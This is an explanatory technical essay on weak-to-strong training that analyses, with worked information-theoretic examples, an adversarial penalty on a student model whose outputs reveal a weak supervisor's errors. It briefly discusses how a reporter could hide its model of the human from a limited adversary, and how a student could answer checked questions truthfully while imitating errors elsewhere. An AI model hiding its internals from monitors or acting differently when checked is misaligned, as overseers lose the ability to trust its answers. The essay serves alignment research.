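# The conflict between fitting weak labels and being uninformative about their errors

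## The student, the weak supervisor and the error-predicting penalty

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model (the student) a task using labels from a less capable source (the weak supervisor), which is either a smaller model or a person. AI safety researchers study it because they expect that people will one day have to train systems whose work they cannot check reliably, and that their labels will contain mistakes. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the labels, including the mistaken ones.

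One conceivable remedy is to penalize the student when its outputs reveal the supervisor's errors. A second network, the adversary, receives those outputs and tries to predict which questions the supervisor got wrong. The better its predictions, the lower the student's score. The hope is that a student that gains nothing from tracking the supervisor's errors will learn to give true answers. One objection is that the penalty works against the rest of the training, since a student that reproduces the labels closely enough seems bound to reveal where they are wrong. The strength of this objection depends on how close a fit it takes to reveal the errors and on what the adversary sees.

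### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers first fine-tune the small model (train it further on a particular task) with true labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune the large model on true labels to find out how well it could have done. Because the researchers have the true answers, they can check the student's answers against them, which nobody could do for a system beyond human understanding.

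Their yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 80%, the student's is 89% and the ceiling is 95%, the student has recovered 9 of the 15 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0. PGR depends on the method, the dataset and the pair of models. On chat preferences, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, got 0.23 from a week of hand-tuning earlier methods and 0.97 from a team of AI agents. On coding problems, the agents' best method got only 0.47, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work.

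PGR also doesn't measure whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes or makes new ones. On 1,000 questions, the student, at 89% accuracy, gets 110 wrong. Those could all be among the supervisor's 200 mistakes, or all on questions that the supervisor got right.

The difference matters because the student could learn two different things from the weak labels. It could learn the task itself. Burns and colleagues argue that pretraining has probably given a large model a good grasp of the task already, so the labels only have to bring that out. Or the student could learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its errors, which is what the training objective directly rewards. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect plain fitting to end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

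Real students usually outperform their supervisors anyway, and theorists are still working out why. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, its training includes stronger regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions), or its training stops before it has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. Regularization and early stopping both keep the student from fitting the weak labels completely. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes a simplified case of early stopping, in which the student copies the components of the supervisor's function that the task needs, while its other components barely change from their starting values.

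This is only partly reassuring. A GPT-4-sized student may have no ready-made features for imitating a much smaller language model. Future systems, as Burns and colleagues point out, will probably have very good representations of how people behave, so imitating people may be the easy thing to learn.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, had already described that danger. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the building's locks and machinery, and it chooses plans with the help of a model that predicts what the security camera will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows one, because the thief has tampered with the camera or left a fake. The model must represent the theft in some form to predict the footage correctly. So the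 designers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on answers from people who have watched the footage.

Two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates what the prediction model represents about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two are indistinguishable on the training data as long as the people answer correctly. Their answers differ only later, on a theft that no viewer could detect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this pair to frame the problem.

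If the people labeling the data make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower training loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside for most of their argument, partly because training might favor the simulator even with perfect data and partly because they see ways to clean the data up. They suggest using AI critics to point out where a human judgment might be wrong, or searching for the few examples with an outsized effect on the reporter. In that discussion, they have in mind error rates as low as one in a billion. Weak-to-strong training starts from a supervisor that may be wrong on one label in five, and at that rate imitating its errors gives a large advantage in training loss.

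In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes one group of entries, which would train a reporter that "isn't useful for figuring out what the human will believe". The reasoning is that a human simulator has to contain a model of the human, so its inner workings should help predict human behaviour. In one version, an auxiliary model tries to predict what the human will do from the reporter's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. Another measures how much the reporter must be perturbed before it predicts people well, and a third looks for structural similarities between the reporter and a network already known to predict people well. These entries got honorable mentions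 of $1,000 but no full prize, because the Center had a counterexample in which the reporter hides its model of the human.

The Alignment Research Center required that, for all penalties of this kind, "predicting human behavior" mean something other than "reporting well". A truthful reporter agrees with people wherever people are right, so its answers help to predict theirs, and a penalty on that would penalize truthful answers. The Center suggested using questions on which the human is uncertain, or the human's own estimates of that uncertainty. Making the supervisor's errors the target is another way to meet the condition, since a student can answer truthfully without information about where the supervisor is wrong.

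The penalty requires true answers to at least some questions, because the adversary needs examples of the supervisor's errors to learn from. Given such examples, a network can realistically learn to predict errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains networks to predict, from the supervisor's internal states, whether a given weak label is correct. It uses these predictions to filter the labels before the student trains, without an adversary.

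### Information in coin flips

To say how much a student's outputs reveal, one needs a measure of information. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, define it as a reduction in uncertainty: whoever rules out half of the probability gains one bit. The entropy H of an uncertain event is the number of bits one gains, on average, by learning the outcome:

H = sum over outcomes of p × log₂(1/p)

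A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of a coin with heads on both sides, which has zero entropy because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.

Mutual information, I(a;b), is the number of bits that knowing a removes from the uncertainty about b. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in five. Before the call, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Afterward, the call has an 80% chance of being right and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the call carried 0.28 bits about the coin. Mutual information is zero only when a and b are independent, and I(a;b) equals I(b;a).

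The conditional version, I(a;b|c), measures how much someone who already knows c learns about b from a, and it can be larger than the plain version. For example, suppose a and b are the results of two fair coin flips, and c is whether they match. I(a;b) is 0 because the flips are independent, but I(a;b|c) is 1 bit because anyone who knows c can work out b from a.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a model that outputs probabilities, gives each forecast a loss of log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a constant forecast of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 0.92 for an overconfident 95%. No constant forecast gets below 0.72, the coin's entropy. To do better, the forecaster needs information about the individual flips, which can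 reduce the average loss by at most the mutual information between that information and the outcome.

*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) uses a decomposition by Achille and Soatto to show that when the inputs do not determine the labels, a network can lower its cross-entropy by storing information about the label noise in its weights. The paper also proves a lower bound on how many training labels a network must mismatch on average, given how much of this information its weights hold. If 80% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits are replaced with random wrong ones, a network whose weights hold no information about the noise must mismatch at least 80% of its training labels on average. If the weights hold one bit per image, the bound falls to 40.5%.

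The student can only memorize random errors like these one by one. A weak supervisor's errors are harder to deal with because they depend on the question, so the student can learn the pattern behind them and repeat it on questions outside its training set.

### The combined objective

Write y for the true label, w for the weak label and e for the error, which is 1 where w differs from y and 0 elsewhere. The student's output, s, is the probability it gives to "yes". The student with weights θ then tries to minimise

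J(θ) = E[log₂ 1/p(w)] + λ × (H(e) − E[log₂ 1/q(e)])

where E is an average over questions. The first term is cross-entropy on the weak labels, with p(w) the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label. The bracket is the adversary's success. An adversary that ignores the student and always quotes the supervisor's overall error rate pays H(e) bits per question. One that finds something useful in s gives a higher probability, q(e), to what actually happened and pays less, and the bracket is the saving. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily that saving counts against the student. At λ = 0 this is ordinary weak-to-strong training.

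The adversary and the student train in turn, the adversary to increase the bracketed term and the student to reduce the whole sum. If the adversary is optimal, the bracketed term equals I(s;e), the mutual information between the student's output and the supervisor's error. The adversary can also receive the true label y along with s. It then starts from H(e|y), the uncertainty about the error once the true label is known, and can reduce it by at most I(s;e|y).

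The objective takes its form from *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016), which trained classifiers for particle physics on a task loss minus λ times an adversary's loss. The formula above differs from that objective only by a constant. The adversary received only the classifier's output and was trained to recover a nuisance parameter, an unknown feature of the measuring conditions that should not affect the result. Louppe and colleagues also described a version that holds the true class fixed. Their theory covers the case in which some classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of the nuisance parameter, and training with an ideal adversary can find it. They note that no such classifier exists when the nuisance parameter affects the correct answer, and λ then sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

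Label errors look like an extreme instance of the bad case, because the student's training target w is built from the forbidden variable e: w is y, flipped wherever e is 1. In physics, a nuisance parameter is a separate quantity from the one the classifier has to predict.

### Two supervisors with 200 errors each

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 pieces of code by whether each contains a bug. Bugs are present in 500 and absent from the other 500, and the supervisor mislabels 200 in total. In Case A, it mislabels 20% of each group. In Case B, it mislabels 30% of the buggy code and 10% of the clean code.

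| | Truth yes, label yes | Truth yes, label no (error) | Truth no, label no | Truth no, label yes (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Case B | 350 | 150 | 450 | 50 |

Both supervisors are 80% accurate, so H(e) is 0.72 bits in both cases, the same as for the biased coin. But the supervisor in Case B labels 600 questions "no", when the correct answer is "no" for only 500. In either case, a perfectly truthful student disagrees with 200 of the labels it trained on, while a perfect imitator agrees with all 1,000 and gets 200 questions wrong.

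The claim to establish is that once a student's loss on the weak labels drops below the lowest value achievable from the true answers alone, its outputs must carry information about where those labels are wrong, and an ideal adversary that also has the true answers will find it. At or above that value, a student can give such an adversary no information about the errors. An adversary without the true answers can fail to detect even a student that imitates the weak supervisor perfectly.

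## What it means for an output to reveal the supervisor's errors

A student can pass one adversary's test and fail another's, depending on what each adversary receives. This problem first came up in research on algorithmic fairness. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains a predictor against an adversary that tries to recover a protected attribute such as gender. If the adversary receives only the predictor's output, the outputs have to be independent of the attribute. If it also receives the true label, the outputs only have to be independent of the attribute among cases with the same true label. The paper notes that these two goals generally conflict.

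If an adversary receives z, the lowest loss it can reach is H(e|z), the uncertainty about the error once z is known. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, rely on the same identity. The penalty should charge the student only for what it adds, so the quantity to count is the drop in loss compared with an adversary that has everything except the student's contribution. Write x for the question itself and r for the student's internal representation, the activations from which it computes its output. Four adversaries then measure four different things:

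- The output-only adversary receives s and gains I(s;e).
- The adversary given the true label receives s and y and gains I(s;e|y).
- The adversary given the input receives s and x and gains I(s;e|x).
- The adversary on the internal representation receives r and gains I(r;e).

### Any two of the label, the truth and the error give the third

On a yes/no question, any two of the weak label, the true label and whether the supervisor erred determine the third. For example, if the weak label is "no" and the true label is "yes", the supervisor erred.

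When an adversary is given the true label y, the error e can be worked out from the weak label w, and w from e, so I(s;e|y) = I(s;w|y). The adversary's penalty therefore applies to whatever the student's output s reveals about w beyond what y already reveals. A student that imitates the supervisor perfectly reveals every error to this adversary. If the student always outputs the true label, the adversary gains no information, because it already has y.

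The same link shows why the adversary should not receive the weak label w. Once w is known, I(s;e|w) = I(s;y|w), so information about the errors is information about the truth. The adversary could find every error of the supervisor by checking where a truthful student disagrees with the label, but it would learn nothing about the errors from a student that imitates the label.

With more than two possible answers, the right answer and the weak label still determine whether the supervisor erred, but knowing the right answer and that the supervisor erred no longer determines the weak label. If the right answer to a four-option question is A and the supervisor got it wrong, the label could be B, C or D, which leaves up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. A student can exploit this by giving most of its probability to the right answer and the rest to the wrong option that would tempt the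 supervisor. As long as the supervisor errs equally often whichever option is the tempting one, the output shows which wrong answer the supervisor would give but not whether it gave it. Then I(s;e|y) is zero although I(s;w|y) is not, and the student fits the weak labels better without a penalty. An adversary that had to predict the supervisor's label, and not only whether it was wrong, would catch this.

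### What the output-only adversary finds in Cases A and B

The output-only adversary has no true labels for comparison. Its judgments of the two supervisors in the code example, each with 200 errors in 1,000 labels, are of little use. Assume for now that the student answers only "yes" or "no".

In Case A, the imitator answers "yes" for 500 pieces of code and "no" for the other 500, and each group includes 100 errors copied from the supervisor. The supervisor's error rate is 20% whichever answer the adversary sees, so the answer gives the adversary no information about the supervisor's errors. The truthful student answers "yes" for the 500 pieces with bugs and "no" for the 500 clean ones. The supervisor mislabeled 100 in each group, so the rate is again 20% for either answer. Both students reveal 0 bits, although the imitator copied every error and the truthful student copied none.

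In Case B, the imitator says "yes" to 400 pieces, with 50 errors among them (12.5%), and "no" to 600, with 150 errors (25%). The entropies of those two rates are 0.544 and 0.811 bits, so the uncertainty that remains is

0.4 × 0.544 + 0.6 × 0.811 ≈ 0.704 bits

That is about 0.018 bits below H(e), which is 0.722. The truthful student's "yes" covers 500 pieces on which the supervisor erred 30% of the time, and its "no" covers 500 on which it erred 10% of the time. What remains is

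0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.469 ≈ 0.675 bits

so truth reveals about 0.047 bits. The penalty on the truthful student is about 2.6 times the penalty on the imitator. This supervisor misses bugs more often than it raises false alarms, so the true answer is a better guide to where it fails than its own label is.

| Bits revealed about the error | Output only, Case A | Output only, Case B | True label given, Case A | True label given, Case B |
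|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 0 | 0.018 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Perfect truth | 0 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

The output-only figures are tiny even in Case B. An adversary scored on accuracy would detect nothing there, because the supervisor is right more often than wrong in every group, so the best guess is always "no error".

This adversary can also favor the truthful student. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 pieces contain bugs and the supervisor again mislabels 20% of each group. It then flags 80 pieces correctly and 180 wrongly, so 69% of its "yes" labels are errors, compared with under 3% of its "no" labels. An imitator's output now reveals about 0.36 bits about the errors, half of the total uncertainty, while a truthful student's output reveals nothing about them. Rare bugs are a realistic assumption, and in this case the output-only penalty correctly falls on the imitator. Whether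 it does so in other cases depends on how common each true answer is and how the errors divide between them, and we need true labels to find that out.

A student that outputs probabilities can reveal more about the supervisor's errors. If it gives every question a slightly different number, such as 0.9713 for one and 0.9714 for another, an unlimited adversary can use the number to identify the question and look up whether the supervisor erred on it. Some proposals in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest had a related leak. They rewarded a reporter for giving another AI useful information, and the reporter could encode information in its phrasing without changing what the answer meant. Some entrants responded by restricting the questions to ones with few possible answers. Rounding the student's probabilities would similarly limit how much information its outputs can carry.

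### Adversaries that can read the question

An adversary with the question in hand may seem the most demanding of all. If it has unlimited computing power, it is useless as a penalty. The student computes s from x, so anyone who has x and can do the same computation learns nothing more from s:

I(s;e|x) = H(e|x) − H(e|x,s) = 0

This holds for the imitator, the truthful student and everything in between. The penalty is zero whatever the weights are, so it can't affect what the student learns. The one exception is when a human supervisor makes a random error that nothing in the question predicts. A student that memorized the error during training can then reveal information about it that the question doesn't contain, but it can't do this on new questions.

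The internal representation leads to almost the same place. No computation on data can add information about something else, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. The student computes r from x and s from r, so

I(s;e) ≤ I(r;e) ≤ I(x;e)

The penalty could affect training if the representation r discarded part of the question x, because I(r;e) could then fall below I(x;e). In standard language models, r apparently discards nothing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the usual design, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last position, and that ordinary training does not change this. The paper also reports billions of comparisons across six models, with no collisions. So r identifies x, and I(r;e) equals I(x;e) for practically any student.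 The penalty is then a positive constant, which has no more effect on training than a penalty of zero.

Researchers who study what language models have learned had already run into this problem. They train probes, small networks that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, under a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the original sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure something about the language and nothing about the model. They argued that models could still differ in how easy the information is to extract, but they knew of hardly any attempt to define ease of extraction.

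*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information for a family V of forecasters, such as all networks of a certain size. It is the drop in loss that the best forecaster in V achieves when it receives extra data. If V contains every possible forecaster, V-information is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use it only after someone has decrypted it.

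Both penalties can therefore be meaningful if the adversary is limited, but it is less clear how limited it has to be. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the internal states at all positions of one layer, in a number of steps that grows only linearly with the prompt's length. They have no efficient method for recovering it from the last state alone, though this is possible in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Even after recovering the prompt, the adversary must still work out for itself where the supervisor goes wrong.

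The adversary finds the supervisor's errors by comparing the weak label w with the true answer y, so what it gains from the student depends on which of the two it can't work out alone. If the supervisor is a small model that the adversary can imitate, but the adversary can't work out the true answers, it can predict w from the question, and a truthful student exposes every error by supplying y. If the adversary can solve the task but can't predict the supervisor, a student that imitates the supervisor exposes the errors instead. The first case seems more likely in weak-to-strong training, because the supervisor is by assumption weaker than the student. A limited adversary that reads the questions could therefore end up penalizing truthful answers.

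Hiding the errors from one limited adversary also guarantees little about others. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, on three datasets common in fairness research, and then attacked them with other families. The defense usually worked against the family used in training and failed against the others. Even a simple network that takes the protected representation as input can recover the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that no linear model can predict the attribute. A four-way linear classifier can still identify the quadrant, which reveals the attribute. They prove that this can't happen for a simplified family of linear models when the output and the attribute are both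 binary.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a reporter that hides its model of the human, is a deliberate version of the same problem. The reporter could scramble the model so thoroughly that unscrambling it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A limited adversary would then find nothing in the reporter's activations that helps it predict people.

### Where the error labels come from

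The weak labels alone can't supply the examples of errors that all four adversaries need. The supervisor in the example is wrong about 200 of 1,000 pieces of code. If the true answers for those 200 were reversed, the supervisor would be right every time, but all 1,000 labels would be the same.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why weak labels alone can't reveal supervisors' errors in numerical predictions. Adding any amount to the target and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the weak labels unchanged, so the two situations can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabeled data. The paper constructs two cases with identical weak labels, where training on a given supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other. Any procedure that uses only those labels must misjudge whether training helps or hurts at least half the time in one of the two cases. Clean labels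 resolve this ambiguity, and the number needed to choose how much weight to give each of several supervisors does not grow with the size of the student's representation. That result does not directly extend to learning which questions a supervisor gets wrong, which is a larger task than weighting a handful of supervisors.

Since this requires true labels, one could object that the adversary is unnecessary. On yes/no questions, anyone who knows which labels are wrong can flip them and train the student on the corrected labels.

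The trusted sample can be small, for example a few hundred of the supervisor's labels that someone has checked carefully. The first term of the objective still averages over all the weak labels, while the penalty averages over only the checked ones. Because the same weights produce all the student's answers, a student that stops reflecting the supervisor's errors on the checked questions may also stop reflecting them on the rest.

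That reply assumes that a penalty is a better use of the trusted labels than training on them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the simpler approach by training an 8-billion-parameter model first on weak labels, priced at 10 cents each, and then on high-quality ones, priced at $1 each. Averaged over five yes/no tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less to spend, a mixture worked best at $256 and $512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best from $1,024 up. A penalty might help at the middle budgets, but it would have to beat this two-stage training, which needs no adversary. Mallen and Belrose did not test a penalty. Their results on larger models also favor the objection. On a multiple-choice exam benchmark, 256 to 1,024 high-quality labels elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge,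 but did not do so reliably for the 8-billion-parameter model. If stronger students need fewer trusted labels, a penalty has less room to improve on training with those labels.

The reply also assumes that errors on the unchecked questions resemble errors on the checked ones. Some evidence supports this. The error predictors in *Trust Functions*, which use the supervisor's internal states, ranked a correct label above a wrong one between 83% and 92% of the time. For general knowledge and mathematics, they were tested on the same type of question they were trained on, but from different benchmarks. The predictors did worse when the type of question changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Even within mathematics, the labels they rated most trustworthy were 95% correct on one benchmark and 69% correct on a harder one. An adversary with access only to the student's output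 has much less information than these predictors had.

The student also must not treat the checked questions as a special case. If it can recognize them, it could answer them truthfully and imitate the supervisor on the rest, which would satisfy both terms of the objective. The Alignment Research Center raised a similar worry about entries that would train a reporter in simulations, where the truth is available. A reporter that translates honestly in simulation might not do so in the real world.

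People can check the questions they understand, which are likely to be the easy ones. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built around this difficulty. One consists of short programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault, and three measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there. Its trusted set has 5,000 easy programs, on which the measurements are always right. Its untrusted set has 20,000 programs, and in 10% of them all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues rule out checking a sample of the untrusted programs, because these represent cases the overseers do not understand. An adversary trained on the trusted set would never encounter an error. H(e) would be zero on that set, so the penalty would be zero for both an imitator and a truthful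 student.

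## Why fitting the weak labels closely enough reveals their errors

The objection to the penalty is that it conflicts with training, which rewards the student for matching the weak labels. Those labels differ from the truth only where the supervisor erred, so a student that matches them more closely than the truth does must have matched some of the errors. To match an error, the student has to answer differently on that question than on others with the same true answer. An adversary that knows the true answer can detect this difference, which raises the penalty.

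The argument requires the student to match the weak labels more closely than the truth does. Suppose the supervisor labels 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the student agrees with 900 of its labels. At most 800 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student copied at least 100 errors. In general, the share of questions on which the student copies an error is at least its agreement rate with the supervisor minus the supervisor's accuracy.

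Copying 100 errors is only the minimum for a student that agrees with 900 labels. On yes/no questions, a student that copies exactly 100 answers 900 questions correctly. It could instead copy all 200 errors and reject 100 correct labels, which would leave it with only 700 correct answers. A student that agrees with 800 labels or fewer need not have copied any errors, since a perfectly truthful student agrees with exactly 800.

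The counting argument uses only the student's yes-or-no answers, but training adjusts its probabilities. The student's loss can fall substantially without any of its answers changing, so we also need a version of the argument in bits.

### From agreement to bits

Let L be the student's average loss on the weak labels, the first term of the combined objective. Four steps connect L to what the adversary learns.

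1. The student's forecast of the label depends only on its output s. No such forecast can have a lower average loss than the uncertainty about w that remains after one learns s, so L ≥ H(w|s).
2. Learning the true answer as well can't increase the average uncertainty, so H(w|s) ≥ H(w|s,y).
3. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(w|s,y) = H(w|y) − I(s;w|y).
4. The earlier identity for yes/no questions gives I(s;w|y) = I(s;e|y).

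Together these give

I(s;e|y) ≥ H(w|y) − L

If the student's loss is k bits below H(w|y), an ideal adversary that has the true label gains at least k bits of information about the supervisor's errors. This holds for any student, training method and pattern of errors, as long as the loss and the adversary's success are averaged over the same questions. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) uses a simpler related inequality, without the true label, to estimate from a classifier's cross-entropy how much information its inputs carry about the labels.

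The inequality is nearly tight for the student that agrees with 900 labels. In Case A, the supervisor mislabels 20% of the buggy code and 20% of the clean code. The student copies 50 of these errors in each group, answers everything else correctly and puts 90% on each of its answers. Its loss is 0.469 bits per question and H(w|y) is 0.722, so it must reveal at least 0.253 bits. The student's answer is wrong on 100 questions, which tells the adversary that the supervisor erred on all of them. The other 900 questions contain the remaining 100 errors, a rate of 11%, which leaves 0.503 bits of uncertainty about each. The average over all the questions is 0.9 × 0.503, or 0.453 bits, so the adversary gains 0.269 bits, slightly more than the minimum.

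The small excess over 0.253 comes from the second step, because the true answer would still help slightly in predicting the weak label even when the student's output is known. If the student's confidence were poorly chosen, the first step would add more excess. When there is no excess from either step, the student's output reveals exactly H(w|y) − L.

### The noise floor

H(w|y) is the uncertainty that remains in the weak label when the true answer is known. It is also the lowest loss a student can reach by predicting the weak label from the true answer alone, so it can serve as a noise floor. In Case A it is 0.722 bits, because one label in five is wrong whichever answer is true. In Case B, where the supervisor mislabels 30% of the buggy code and 10% of the clean code, it is the average of 0.881 and 0.469, or 0.675 bits.

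A student reaches the floor by giving the true answer with the right level of confidence. In Case A it puts 80% on the true answer every time. In Case B it puts 70% on "bug" when there is one and 90% on "no bug" when there is none. Its predictions capture everything in the labels that the truth can explain, and they reveal nothing about the errors to an adversary that already knows the truth.

A student can also have any loss above the floor without revealing the weak labels' errors, because it can keep giving the true answer and change only its confidence. In Case A, a student that puts 99% on every true answer has a weak-label loss of 1.34 bits, which is nearly twice the floor and worse than the 1 bit it would get by putting 50% on everything. Training could lower this loss to the floor of 0.722 bits just by making the student less confident, which wouldn't increase the penalty, so the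 conflict starts only below the floor.

| Student in Case A | Weak-label loss, L | Least it must reveal | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, 99% confidence | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |
| True answer, 80% confidence | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but copies the label with certainty on 100 random questions | 0.650 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Copies 100 errors, 90% confidence | 0.469 | 0.253 | 0.269 |
| Copies every label with certainty | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

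The objection therefore needs a student that fits the weak labels better than the truth does, not just one that fits them well. It also depends on what the adversary can see. The inequality puts no lower limit on I(s;e), and in Case A the perfect imitator in the last row reveals nothing to an adversary that sees only the student's outputs.

With more than two possible answers, the level at which the student must start to reveal errors is lower. Anyone who knows both the label and the truth knows whether the supervisor erred, so H(w|s,y) is at least H(e|s,y), and the same steps lead to

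I(s;e|y) ≥ H(e|y) − L

Suppose a supervisor gets 20% of four-option questions wrong and picks each of the three wrong options equally often. The noise floor H(w|y) is then 1.04 bits, and H(e|y) is 0.72 bits. The student described earlier, which predicts the tempting wrong option but not whether the supervisor chose it, can therefore reach a loss up to 0.32 bits below the noise floor.

### Getting below the floor by memorizing

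On the training questions themselves, a student can get below the floor by storing individual labels in its weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues worked out how much it has to store. Let x and w stand, for the moment, for all n training questions and all n of their labels together. The expected total loss on the training set is then

H(w|x) − I(θ;w|x) + D

H(w|x) is the uncertainty about the labels for someone who knows the questions and how such labels are distributed. D is never negative and measures how far the student's predictions are from that distribution. I(θ;w|x) is the information the weights contain about these particular labels beyond what the questions imply. Only this term is subtracted, so once D is zero, the student can lower its training loss further only by memorizing labels.

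Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had derived a longer version for the case where the general relation between inputs and labels is unknown, with an extra term for what the weights have not yet captured about that relation. They point out that learning the relation takes a limited amount of information however large the dataset is, while memorizing noise takes an amount proportional to the number of examples.

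From the decomposition, Harutyunyan and colleagues go on to a theorem about mismatches. Let mᵢ be 1 if the student's answer differs from the i-th training label and 0 otherwise, and let k be the number of possible answers. Then

expected number of mismatches ≥ [H(w|x) − I(θ;w|x) − sum of H(mᵢ)] / log₂(k − 1)

The proof uses Fano's inequality. If guesses about the labels are wrong at a rate r, the remaining uncertainty per label is at most H(r) + r × log₂(k − 1) bits. The first term covers whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers which of the other k − 1 answers is the label. The student's weights leave at least H(w|x) − I(θ;w|x) bits of uncertainty about the weak labels as a whole, so the student must mismatch them often enough for the bound, summed over all the labels, to be at least that large.

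This explains the earlier figures for handwritten digits with 80% of the labels randomly wrong. Each label carries 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it is wrong and another 0.8 × 3.17 bits about which wrong digit it shows, for a total of 3.26 bits. If the weights store none of this information, the mismatch rate must be at least 80% by Fano's inequality. Storing one bit per label leaves 2.26 bits, which lowers the minimum to 40.5%. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the theorem gives a looser limit when some wrong labels are more common than others.

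On yes/no questions log₂(k − 1) is zero, and the paper has a separate version for that case:

H(r) ≥ H(w|x)/n − I(θ;w|x)/n

Suppose the questions determine the true answers and the supervisor in Case A makes its errors by flipping one answer in five at random. H(w|x)/n is then 0.722 bits. A student that matches 900 of the 1,000 labels has a mismatch rate of 0.1, and H(0.1) is 0.469, so its weights must store at least 0.253 bits per label, or 253 bits in total. The student needs this much information about the errors to match the labels more closely than the true answers do, and because the errors are random, it can get the information only by memorizing. The earlier inequality gave the same 0.253 for what a student with this agreement must reveal at 90% confidence.

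Harutyunyan reports in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023) that dropout and weight decay, two common forms of regularization, only slowed such memorization in the experiment on digits. This result is part of the group's argument for its own training method, which directly limits the stored information.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

A student that has memorized random errors is below the floor on its training questions, but it may be perfectly truthful on all others. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic in which some of the training answers were wrong, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models learned to do the task first and memorized the wrong answers afterward. They ended up reproducing almost all of the wrong answers while also getting almost all new problems right. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also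 trained models on arithmetic with noisy labels, but its models quickly matched every training label, the wrong ones even faster than the right ones, and improved on new problems only much later. In both cases, an adversary would find plenty of information about the errors on the training questions and little or none on new ones.

If the weak supervisor is a small model that always gives the same label to the same question, someone who knows the questions and how the model works has no uncertainty about the labels. H(w|x) is therefore zero, and so is I(θ;w|x) for every student. By this measure the labels contain no noise, and a student that has learned to repeat the supervisor's mistakes has memorized nothing. It has learned a general but wrong relation between questions and labels. H(w|y) is still 0.722 bits, however, because the true answer alone doesn't predict the mistakes. The bound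 on the adversary therefore has to compare the student with someone who knows the true answers, not someone who knows the questions.

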